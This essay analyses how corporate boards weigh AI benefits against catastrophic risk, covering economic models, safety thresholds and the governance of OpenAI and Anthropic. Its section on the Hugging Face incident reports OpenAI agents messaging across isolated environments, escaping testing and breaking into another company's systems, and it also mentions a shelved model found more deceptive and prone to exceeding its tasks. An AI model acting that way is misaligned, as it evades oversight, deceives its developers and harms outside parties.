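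How long society should run the AI depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to people, which economists measure with a number called risk aversion, or *γ*. If *γ* is 1, doubling a person's consumption adds the same wellbeing however rich she is, so society should run the AI for 40 years, multiply consumption by 55 and accept a one in three chance of extinction. If *γ* is 2, wellbeing has an upper limit, so society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% chance of extinction.

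The result is just as sensitive to the risk. If *δ* is 2% instead of 1%, *g*/*δ* falls to 5, which is already below 6, and society should not use the AI at all. Jones calls both figures "completely made up", and experts could not tell a board which is closer to the truth.

### Two boards with the same facts

In a second version of the model, society faces all the extinction risk at the moment it adopts the AI. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year.

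| Risk aversion (*γ*) | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Suppose two boards agree that an AI system would bring 10% growth and carries a 10% risk of extinction. A board whose *γ* is close to 1 goes ahead because it would accept a risk of up to 35%, while a board whose *γ* is 2 refuses because its limit is 4.9%. Both have calculated correctly and neither is greedy or careless, so even an auditor with access to every document could not say which had failed in its duty to humanity.

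If the boards then learn that the AI would also halve the death rate, both go ahead. Longer lives matter this much because an extra year of life, unlike extra money, does not lose value as people get richer. So the answer to a factual question about medicine can sometimes settle a dispute that seemed to be about values.

The range widened further when Jones gave more weight to future generations, in the case where *γ* is 2 and AI brings infinite consumption. The acceptable risk fell to 3.1% if AI did nothing for life expectancy, because extinction would be a greater loss. It rose to 91% if AI halved the death rate, because many more generations would enjoy the longer lives.

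The formula's result also depends on how much a person consumes. With *γ* at 2, a year of life is worth 6 years' consumption to the average American, 2.5 to someone who consumes half as much and 13 to someone who consumes twice as much. If *g*/*δ* is 5, only the poorest of the three wants the AI. This assumes that growth raises everyone's consumption at the same rate, and growth from AI may not. Still, the result suggests that a board of wealthy people could sincerely choose more caution than most of the world would want.

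Jones leaves out two things that matter to a board. Safety research might lower the risk, so waiting could be better than either using the AI or giving it up. The model also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, though many would consider extinction much worse. An online extension of the model, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, added the option of a pause. Its August 2025 version, which corrects an error in the code, finds that a pause is the best choice in some cases. Another reply, *Modifying Jones' AI Dilemma Model*, assumes that society can decide about AI collectively but calls this "a big if".

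### Thresholds that trigger safeguards

Because estimates of AI's social benefits and costs are so unreliable, AI companies mostly use thresholds. They list dangerous capabilities, test their models for them, and promise stronger safeguards or a halt if a model has them.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes models with High capability, which could make existing routes to severe harm worse, and models with Critical capability, which could open new ones. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI will not deploy such models until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

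That month, the company was testing a model called Astra. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had Critical capability in hacking. A threshold can therefore work without a precise probability, if the company acts whenever it cannot show that a model is below the threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had crossed the threshold. Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had delayed parts of its development and release, and now judged the safeguards sufficient.

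In one set of tests, people tried to trick Astra into helping with forbidden hacking. It refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model. Whether 91.5% is enough depends on how much damage the other 8.5% could do and what people would lose if OpenAI delayed release until the figure reached 99%. OpenAI acknowledged that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including computer defense, but it did not compare the remaining risk with the benefits of releasing the model.

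A threshold can be a good substitute for weighing benefits against costs, but it ignores the size of the benefits. In the release decision, a rule against releasing any model with more than a 0.5% chance of disaster would have given the right answer both times. If the model's benefits to outsiders were ten times larger, at $30 billion, releasing it at once would be worth $28 billion to society, compared with $23.9 billion for testing it first, but the rule would still require the tests. The rule would also allow the release of a nearly useless model with a 0.4% chance of disaster, even though its expected harm is $1.6 billion.

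The argument for still using thresholds is that directors can set them before they know how much money a particular model will make. A board that weighs the benefits separately for each model can justify almost any release. But a company can also change its thresholds. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Since February 2026, Anthropic has treated its strictest standards as recommendations for the whole industry and does not promise to follow them alone. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the change broke promises people had relied on, and described flexibility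 as the new policy's basic principle.

The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), goes beyond a pure threshold by requiring the company to publish a risk report every three to six months explaining whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. The chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether they do, then tell the board and the trust. The board and the trust must approve the report only if the company relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models are dangerous anyway.

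In the first of these reports, from February 2026, Anthropic listed benefits such as discounts of 70% to 75% for nonprofits and tools that more than 10,000 scientists had used in the past 28 days, but it did not estimate the value of any of them. It concluded in a single sentence that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test" because the work kept the company in a position to do potentially beneficial things. Almost any profitable decision would pass that test. Anthropic said that it considered the risks low and might discuss the benefits in more detail if the risks rose. A rough comparison is enough when the risk is low, but the survey of 16 staff was an important part of the evidence for low risk.

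### Waiting to learn more

A board that does not know how risky a model is can delay its release to study the risk. Suppose releasing a model now would be worth $5 billion to society, leaving aside a possible disaster that would do $400 billion of harm. The board thinks a 0.2% chance of disaster and a 2% chance are equally likely, so the expected harm is $4.4 billion and the expected gain from immediate release is $0.6 billion. A two-month study would reveal the true risk but reduce the value of a release to $3.9 billion. If the risk turns out to be 0.2%, the board releases the model, for an expected gain of $3.1 billion. If the risk is 2%, the board cancels the release and the gain is zero. The study therefore raises the expected gain from $0.6 billion to $1.55 billion.

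The value of waiting depends on what people learn in the meantime. If the board learns nothing from the study, the expected harm is still $4.4 billion but the release is now worth only $3.9 billion, so the delay has made a worthwhile project no longer worth doing.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan studies this problem over a whole period of AI development. The paper considers a regulator that wants to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe without delaying progress by more than a year, so that a rival does not catch up. The cap is close to 1% a month, a figure suggested by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A company that stayed at 1% for a year would still have about an 11% chance of causing a catastrophe.

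In Gan's main scenario, the most advanced model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the regulator's cap allows without new safety research. A laboratory that used all its computing power for safety research would halve the danger every 2.9 months and need at least 17.2 months to meet the cap. Development would take 18 months at full speed, so the regulator can let it take up to 30. If safety research turned out to be less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could both meet the cap and finish development within 30 months. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, and Gan's figures come from the AI Futures Project's judgements.

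A pause would also not remove every danger. According to Gan, it would stop the risk from training a stronger model, but the risk from models already in use would continue. Anthropic is unsure even whether faster development makes AI more dangerous, because moving faster leaves less time for research and regulation but might also keep democracies ahead of authoritarian governments.

Delaying the release of a model can cause irreversible losses, such as the death of a patient before a new treatment arrives. The usual economic argument for waiting is that a company can release a model later but cannot undo a catastrophe, which is true but leaves out these losses.

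### What a profit-seeking board can ignore

A profit-seeking board also has to guess at rare disasters, since one could bankrupt the company. But it only has to estimate the damage to the company, and can ignore any harm beyond the value of what the company owns. It does not have to weigh the benefit to a patient against the harm to the victim of an attack, because every shareholder receives the same number of dollars per share.

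A profit-seeking board can also largely avoid the question of risk aversion that divided the two boards. An investor who worries about one AI company can spread her money across hundreds of others, so directors can take risks that would be too great for someone with everything at stake in one company. Humanity cannot diversify against extinction, so a board that acts for humanity has to choose a degree of risk aversion, *γ*, at least implicitly, and the law does not specify what it should be.

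None of this makes profit a better measure of social benefit. A board that ignores effects on outsiders in practice values them at zero, which is easy to calculate but may be less accurate than a rough estimate. Many decisions also do not require a precise number. In Gan's scenario, one policy reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% at full speed to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. Gan does not convert the risk and the services into a common unit, and a board that believed those figures would hardly need to. Imprecise weights are most likely to change a decision when the options are close, and then a mistake does relatively little harm. Wrong probabilities can do far more harm, because a board that believes the risk is 1% when it is 75% will think a disastrous choice is clearly right.

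A mission-bound board is more at risk of mistakenly defining the public benefit as whatever the company already does. Shortly before Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, experts quoted in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* said the company's structure gave it wide latitude to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, described Silicon Valley as an echo chamber where people sincerely believe their work is good for humanity. She said someone immersed in it might not ask the right questions about measurement. She expected the real test to come when the public benefit became costly.

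Anthropic's prospectus uses the term "Company Purpose" 42 times, according to the Los Angeles Times, but warns that the company cannot assure investors it will achieve that purpose. Stavros Gadinis of Berkeley, quoted in the same article as Kreps, was more hopeful about disclosure. He expected a listed company to face many more questions and to want to answer them to earn investors' trust. But investors are likely to ask most about risks to their money, so the answers may reveal less about harm to outsiders.

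### Who may decide for the public

Even a board that measured the benefits and costs of AI well would be deciding how much danger other people should live with, and most of those people had no say in choosing its members.

In a survey published by Anthropic, only 15% of Americans said they trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used. When asked what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, 47% chose making companies legally liable for harm and 44% chose putting safety before growth. The 15% figure is for AI companies in general, so people might trust a board with a public mission somewhat more. But these answers are little evidence that the public has authorized anyone at Anthropic or OpenAI to make these decisions.

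Shareholders have a good claim to decide what happens to their own money, but a weak one to decide for people who own no shares. Their votes depend on how much stock they hold, and they receive a much larger part of AI's profits than they bear of its risks. They therefore have a reason to accept a gamble that a poorer person with no shares would reject, even though Jones's model suggests that wealth alone should make people more cautious.

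A legislature has a much stronger claim, for the reasons Friedman gave, and its rules bind every developer in the country. Both companies accept some of this argument. Anthropic (2026) has proposed that developers be accountable to the government for catastrophic risks, and OpenAI says it will push for international ways of deciding when AI development should slow or stop. But one country's legislature does not represent people in other countries, whom a disaster would also kill. Until legislators act, even a company that waits for their permission has to decide whether to carry on as before.

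Another possibility is a citizens' panel, a group of ordinary people chosen by lot who hear evidence from experts and then deliberate. Its members could not estimate the chance that a model will help start a pandemic, but they are as qualified as any director to say how long a delay they would accept to reduce that chance from 1% to 0.4%. They would also include people who are poorer than the directors and may want to take more risk. The panel's answers would depend heavily on who chose the experts and worded the questions, and a panel drawn from one country would leave out foreigners, as that country's legislature does.

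A company could ask a panel to set the limit and require its directors to follow that limit. The panel could not meet before every release, so the directors would still have to judge whether each model was within the limit, using the same uncertain estimates.

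## What nonprofit control has done at OpenAI

A nonprofit board has controlled OpenAI since 2015, longer than any mission-bound board has controlled a rival developer. It has since fired and rehired the chief executive, given up some of its powers so the company could raise money, and formally requested two delays to new models.

### A charity with a company inside it

OpenAI's original purpose as a nonprofit was to benefit society by making its findings public and royalty-free, according to *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*, an article in The Conversation by Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University.

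Microsoft put $1 billion into the for-profit subsidiary that OpenAI added in 2019, and its total investment had passed $13 billion by 2024. Microsoft had no seat on the nonprofit's board. It could receive profits of up to 100 times its initial investment, and any profit above the investors' caps would go to the nonprofit.

Formally, this gave the mission-bound board nearly complete control. The nonprofit managed the subsidiary, and investors could not vote out the nonprofit's directors. The nonprofit also kept the right to govern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human work, if OpenAI built it.

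The profit cap was a weak restraint on Microsoft, which could earn $100 billion on its first $1 billion before the cap applied. Until then, it had as much reason to want fast growth as an investor in any other company. The nonprofit also shrank once the business existed. Its expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, according to WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). The directors kept their legal authority over the company but had almost no organisation of their own to help them use it.

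### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the board fired Sam Altman. Four of its six members made the decision: OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three directors from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. In a public statement, they accused Altman of not being consistently candid with the board but gave no examples. The sixth member, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, resigned the same day.

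Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to quit unless the directors resigned. The board reinstated Altman five days after firing him, and several directors who had opposed him left, as the Los Angeles Times' *Coalition urges California attorney general to halt OpenAI’s for-profit transition* (2025) recounts. The departing directors were Sutskever, McCauley and Toner. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a software executive, became chair.

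The directors lost because they could not run the company without its staff and Microsoft's computers. They had the legal power they needed, since no shareholder could overrule them.

It is less clear whether the board fired Altman to put safety before profit. Toner said in a 2024 interview that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch on Twitter. WilmerHale, a law firm that investigated for OpenAI's new board, concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. Both accounts can be true, because directors who cannot rely on what the chief executive tells them cannot judge the company's risks, even if no particular product worries them. But the episode doesn't show how a mission-bound board would choose between a safe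 product and a profitable one, because the directors never said they faced that choice.

Fried and Reiter count the firing as a failure for both the investors and the mission. It also did the nonprofit lasting harm. Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* reports that investors balked at nonprofit control after the firing, and that OpenAI's lawyers told the attorney general in 2025 that many potential investors had declined to invest because of the company's structure. Obsolete also notes that Bloomberg had described the October 2024 funding round as oversubscribed. Both can be true, since some investors may refuse to invest while others offer more than the company will accept, but the shortage of willing investors was evidently not severe.

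### The restructuring of 2025

Investors gave OpenAI $6.6 billion in late 2024 on terms that would turn the money into debt unless the company converted to a more conventional for-profit business. SoftBank, a Japanese conglomerate, later agreed to invest $30 billion but could take back $10 billion of it if the restructuring failed.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that a public benefit corporation (PBC) run the business while the nonprofit concentrated on charitable work in areas such as health care and education. The nonprofit would have been a minority shareholder with no control. More than 50 California nonprofits, foundations and labour groups petitioned the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to intervene. OpenAI replied in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition contained "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus.

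In May 2025, OpenAI abandoned its plan to end nonprofit control. Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had prompted the change, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Delaware's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit. For OpenAI, that means all of humanity. SoftBank's finance chief said of the new plan that, from SoftBank's perspective, "nothing has really changed".

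OpenAI's restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025. The table compares the company's structure before and after, based on Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). The group campaigned against the restructuring, and Page Hedley, who co-wrote the statement, worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018.

| | Structure from 2019 | Proposal of December 2024 | Outcome in October 2025 |
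|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Nonprofit's control | Manages the business | None | Appoints directors and can veto safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profit above the caps | Roughly 9% to 19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares if the price rises tenfold |

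The attorneys general therefore preserved much of what OpenAI had proposed to remove, but the nonprofit still ended up with less control than it had in 2023. Not For Private Gain objects in particular that the mission does not come first in other decisions where it might conflict with profit, such as lobbying.

### What the attorneys general obtained

OpenAI signed the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) the day before the restructuring, and Delaware imposed similar conditions. Under these agreements, the OpenAI Foundation holds a special class of stock that gives it the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors. Only the Foundation can decide to give up that stock.

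The Foundation can also remove directors, but so can shareholders, by a two-thirds vote. Shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the Foundation voted its 26% against a dismissal, about nine-tenths of the remaining shares would have to vote for it, and the Foundation would still choose the replacement. Investors would find it much harder to take over this board than an ordinary one.

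On safety and security, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. In the hypothetical release decision, directors who ignore the company's profit make the right choice about testing in both versions. Testing makes outsiders $1.8 billion better off when the model is risky and $0.36 billion worse off when it is much safer.

The Conversation reported that OpenAI had dropped "safely" from the mission statement on its 2024 tax form. This change matters less for the directors' legal duties than it may seem, because the memorandum takes the mission from the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, not its tax form, and the duty explicitly covers safety.

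The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has a contractual right to approve the PBC's actions on safety and security. It can require safeguards and halt a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The committee's chair cannot sit on the PBC's board but can attend all its meetings. The chair receives everything the PBC's directors regularly receive, plus any other information they get about safety and security.

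The PBC must also give the nonprofit the staff, technology and other resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides.

These are strong powers, but their limits are not public. OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the SSC its approval right, the 2024 document that lists the committee's authorities, or its definition of "safety and security". A military supply contract could count as a safety question or as an ordinary sale. Not For Private Gain asks whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

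The agreements protect the board from shareholders but do little to protect it from suppliers. As part of the restructuring, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to provide OpenAI's cloud computing, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of it from Microsoft (Fortune, 2025). A board that wanted to slow the company down would still have to account for that commitment.

Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Public Citizen had already told the attorneys general that OpenAI had functioned as a for-profit corporation since at least November 2023. OpenAI maintains, in a statement by its chair, that the nonprofit holds "the authority that guides our future" (Taylor (2025), *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit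 and PBC*).

### Two delays and a shelved model

Some evidence of the kind Weissman wanted came out in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, which Musk lost because he sued too late. Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC, testified that the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed. He said its questions and requests for data had held up a model many other times before the committee's final review. He also said nobody had pushed back.

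The testimony shows that the committee does more than approve what managers propose, but nobody has made public the details needed to judge how much more, including which models it delayed, for how long and why. A week's delay to finish a test costs a company little, and a profit-seeking board might ask for the same. Managers' lack of resistance could mean that they accept the committee's authority, or that it has never asked for anything expensive.

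In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its permitted tasks. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

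Jain attributes the decision to the company's own tests and standards, which is not evidence that the SSC took part. The committee may have pressed for the decision in private, or managers may have made it on their own, perhaps expecting the committee to object otherwise. OpenAI also had commercial reasons for caution. A model that deceives users and exceeds its instructions is hard to sell to businesses, and the company was already under investigation over an incident that summer.

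### The Hugging Face incident

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. About 700 AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, took part over a weekend.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a September report by the advocacy groups Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, is the fullest assessment of what the incident means for nonprofit control. The report calls it the most significant test so far of the arrangements the attorneys general secured.

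The report describes several points at which someone could have intervened. In May a team at OpenAI noticed that agents in supposedly separate environments were exchanging messages, but did not understand the significance. On 27 June staff responding to suspicious activity traced it to a test and advised that stopping the test "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing three days later. The company did not realise that its models had attacked Hugging Face until about a week afterwards, when Hugging Face had already announced the break-in.

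OpenAI has said that the SSC is overseeing its investigation, but not what the committee knew beforehand. If managers had told the committee about the earlier warnings and it let the tests continue, it misjudged the danger. If they had not told it, the committee had no chance to judge. In that case, the chair's right to see what the PBC's directors see would have helped only if someone had told those directors about the warnings.

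The two explanations call for different remedies, but employees who worked with the models daily missed the significance of the messages in May. Part-time directors reading summaries would probably have missed it too, unless they had their own experts looking for such problems.

A committee that mainly examines finished models would also act too late to prevent this kind of accident, because the agents did their damage during testing, before OpenAI had released the models involved. The SSC's authority extends to model development, so it could have required better monitoring or a halt to the tests. But the only formal uses of its power that Kolter described were requests to delay models.

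Not For Private Gain also found problems with OpenAI's use of its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had committed to working out the safeguards for Critical capability before any model reached that level. It did pause some work on Astra in August, but Astra reached that level before the safeguards were worked out. The company had also not updated the framework since April 2025, although the framework calls for a review at least once a year. Checking whether managers have kept to such a schedule takes no technical expertise, so a part-time committee could have done it.

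OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and said it was improving its test environments and spending more on detecting misbehaviour, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside groups, including METR and Apollo Research, would evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring. If the SSC receives their findings directly, they could give it a source of information other than the company's managers.

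California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it had "misled and endangered the public" (California Department of Justice, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI itself reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*). The state is asking a court to order changes, take away any profits from the alleged misconduct and impose penalties. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on the claims.

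California is suing the OpenAI Foundation as well as the PBC, so the defendants include the body that is supposed to protect the public from the company. But the state's two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance, do not depend on OpenAI's charitable mission, and California could bring similar claims against an ordinary corporation. The suit is therefore about whether OpenAI broke laws that apply to every developer, and the court may never decide whether OpenAI's directors put the mission first.

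Pusateri has a point about other developers, since models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems in 2026, and Meta has an ordinary profit-seeking board. Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's incident arguably the most serious of the three, partly because OpenAI had seen early signs and failed to deal with them properly. Three cases are too few to show that one kind of board is more careful than another, but nonprofit control did not prevent a failure at OpenAI that also occurred at companies without it.

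### The same people on both boards

In early September 2026, the Foundation had ten directors, and all except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. To dismiss a PBC director, the Foundation's directors would have to dismiss one of their own.

The overlap between the boards is less harmful on safety and security, where directors of both must consider only the mission. Someone who sits on both boards therefore has the same legal duty in each role. The overlap is a bigger problem for other decisions, such as pricing or lobbying, where the PBC's board may balance the mission against profit but the nonprofit's board may not. It also leaves few directors who can review a disputed decision without having helped make it.

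Not For Private Gain also counted six of the ten directors as having had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models, and D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined in July, lead the financial companies Nubank and BNY, which are also customers. Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres.

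Another critical review, the website *OpenAI Report Card*, appears to come from EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition that has lobbied Bonta over the restructuring. It puts Altman's personal stakes in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI at more than $2 billion in total. It also cites a $20 billion contract that OpenAI signed with Cerebras about two months after the memorandum. Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo owned shares in Cerebras.

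These ties do not prove that anyone voted for private gain. A customer has reasons to want safe models as well as early access to them. A supplier has a simpler interest, because it sells more as OpenAI expands, whether or not the expansion is wise. Someone with shares in suppliers could therefore profit from hasty expansion without owning any of OpenAI.

The memorandum requires a majority of the PBC's directors to be independent, but lets the PBC's board decide whether an outside interest compromises a director's judgement. Not For Private Gain accepts that OpenAI complies if "independent" excludes only employees and managers, since Altman is the only one on the board, but considers compliance doubtful under any broader definition. The EyesOnOpenAI coalition asked Bonta in May 2026 to examine whether the structure adequately protects against conflicts of interest, according to the Economic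 Security Project, whose California director belongs to the coalition.

### Who does the checking

Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help it oversee the PBC. Kolter's trial testimony indicated that the nonprofit made its first full-time hires only in early 2026, and the ones OpenAI has announced handle grants and general operations. At the same trial, Taylor described the PBC as "the part of OpenAI that does AI research and ensures safety" and the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization".

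Taylor was asked whether the nonprofit employed safety researchers, so the answer may not have covered all of the nonprofit's duties. Engineers in the company have to do most of the safety work. But someone also has to check that work, and Taylor, the chair of both boards, did not mention the nonprofit's role in checking it.

The memorandum entitles the nonprofit to whatever people and resources it reasonably needs, but the nonprofit has to ask for them. *OpenAI Report Card* describes staffing the SSC as an obligation under the memorandum, which is stricter than the text. The nonprofit's board has final say in any dispute, so it could quickly give the committee a team of experts. If the committee still has no staff, the most likely reason is that the board, made up almost entirely of PBC directors, has not insisted on it.

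The Foundation did add expertise on 9 September 2026, when it appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. While working at OpenAI, Christiano helped develop the standard method of training AI models from human feedback, and he later advised the US government on AI. He attends the PBC's board meetings as a non-voting observer, according to TuttoTech's *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026).

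In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that developers should slow down if necessary. He did not present his appointment as an endorsement of OpenAI's practices, and asked people to judge the company by behaviour that outsiders can verify.

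A director with these views is unlikely to approve a release just to please investors. But Christiano has only one of the eleven votes on the nonprofit's board, and nine of the other ten directors also serve on the PBC's board. His influence will depend mainly on how the SSC uses its approval right and whether the rest of the board supports the committee when it disagrees with managers.

The appointment also met the attorneys general's late October 2026 deadline for having a second director who served only on the nonprofit's board. California's version of the requirement refers to a "current" director, which could mean that one of the existing directors had to leave the PBC's board. Delaware's version requires only that two directors not be on it. *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that Christiano's arrival satisfied the requirement but calls it the bare minimum.

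### Grants and the missing report

The Foundation has been more visible as a donor. In October 2025 it committed $25 billion to causes such as health research, without saying when it would spend the money. In March 2026 it pledged at least $1 billion over the following year, including for work on the effects of AI on jobs and children's mental health. In 2024 the nonprofit gave away only $7.6 million.

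Not For Private Gain praises the Foundation's choice of causes and some of the people hired to run its programmes, but finds the pace of giving slow. The Foundation's stake in OpenAI is worth nearly $200 billion, and a billion dollars is about half a percent of that. American law requires a private foundation to pay out about 5% a year, which would be around $10 billion. Most of the Foundation's wealth is in shares that are not publicly traded, which are harder to sell than most foundations' assets. Still, if its leaders are right that AGI may arrive within a few years, money that helps people prepare for it will do more good now than later.

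The grants may be valuable, but they are poor evidence about nonprofit control because they do not depend on it. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University who studies nonprofits, told WTOP that an equally important question was whether the product itself was serving humanity as the founders had envisioned.

OpenAI has to address that question in the annual public report it promised the attorneys general. As of early September 2026, it had not published the first one, which Not For Private Gain expected soon because the restructuring's first anniversary fell in late October. Outsiders have to take much of OpenAI's compliance on trust. In its review of the 20 conditions, the group rated OpenAI compliant on five and presumed compliance on eight more because it saw no sign of a breach. It considered three potentially breached: the duty to consider only the mission, the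 provision of resources and the independence of directors.

Not For Private Gain calls for the report to disclose when and why the SSC delayed models, what managers told it before the Hugging Face attack, and how many people work for it. It also asks whether the nonprofit's powers will survive a stock market listing, which OpenAI plans for 2027 or sooner. Under the memorandum, the PBC needs the nonprofit's written approval to create other shares that vote on directors. California must also receive 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to losing its sole right to appoint the PBC's directors. Investors in a listing could therefore gain a vote on those directors only if the nonprofit's board agreed.

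## What the trust and the founders can do at Anthropic

Anthropic went public before OpenAI. In November 2026 it raised $81.3 billion in its public offering and another $26 billion in a private sale of shares, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* The buyers got a claim on the company's profits but almost no say in its decisions. Most of the power belongs to the seven founders and to the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, who have no financial stake in the company.

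### Five classes of shares

The table shows how Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for the offering, divides votes and profits among five classes of stock.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | One per share, at most 49.9% of the total on general matters | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
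| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

Amazon and Google, two of Anthropic's largest backers, hold Class N shares, which carry no general vote (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Anthropic also put Class N shares worth about 5% of the company into its own Public Benefit Fund.

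Each of the seven founders has one vote in Founder LLC, and a majority directs the Class F share. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four founders can therefore control the share. If no majority agrees, the share's votes follow the split among Class A holders.

The founders' financial stake is much smaller than their voting power. Their holdings listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* total about 1.7 billion Class A shares, roughly a tenth of the company. In the invented release decision, two months of testing cost the company $0.5 billion in profit. The founders would bear about $50 million of that, or about $10 million after giving away the 80% of their equity they have pledged. They would keep their 50.1% of the votes either way. They can therefore be generous to the public with little financial loss to themselves, but they could also persist in a bad decision while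 other people bear most of the losses.

The trust is the unusual part of Anthropic's design, since founder control is common in the industry. Lichtenberg notes that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock.

### Who chooses the seven directors

The trust elects four of the seven directors. Accounts differ on who elects the seventh because the rules changed when the company listed. Before the listing, investors who held preferred stock from private funding rounds elected Yasmin Razavi of the venture capital firm Spark Capital. The listed company has no preferred stock, and the founders' share carries 50.1% of the vote for every director the trust does not elect. The founders can therefore fill all three remaining seats, including the one investors used to fill.

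It is less clear which of the directors in office before the listing were chosen by the trust. Fried and Reiter counted Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, among the trust's four in April 2026. The pseudonymous blogger loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, attributed her seat to ordinary shareholders and concluded by elimination that the trust had chosen Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both sources agree that the trust chose Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. If Fried and Reiter are right, one of the directors meant to represent financially disinterested trustees had billions of dollars at stake.

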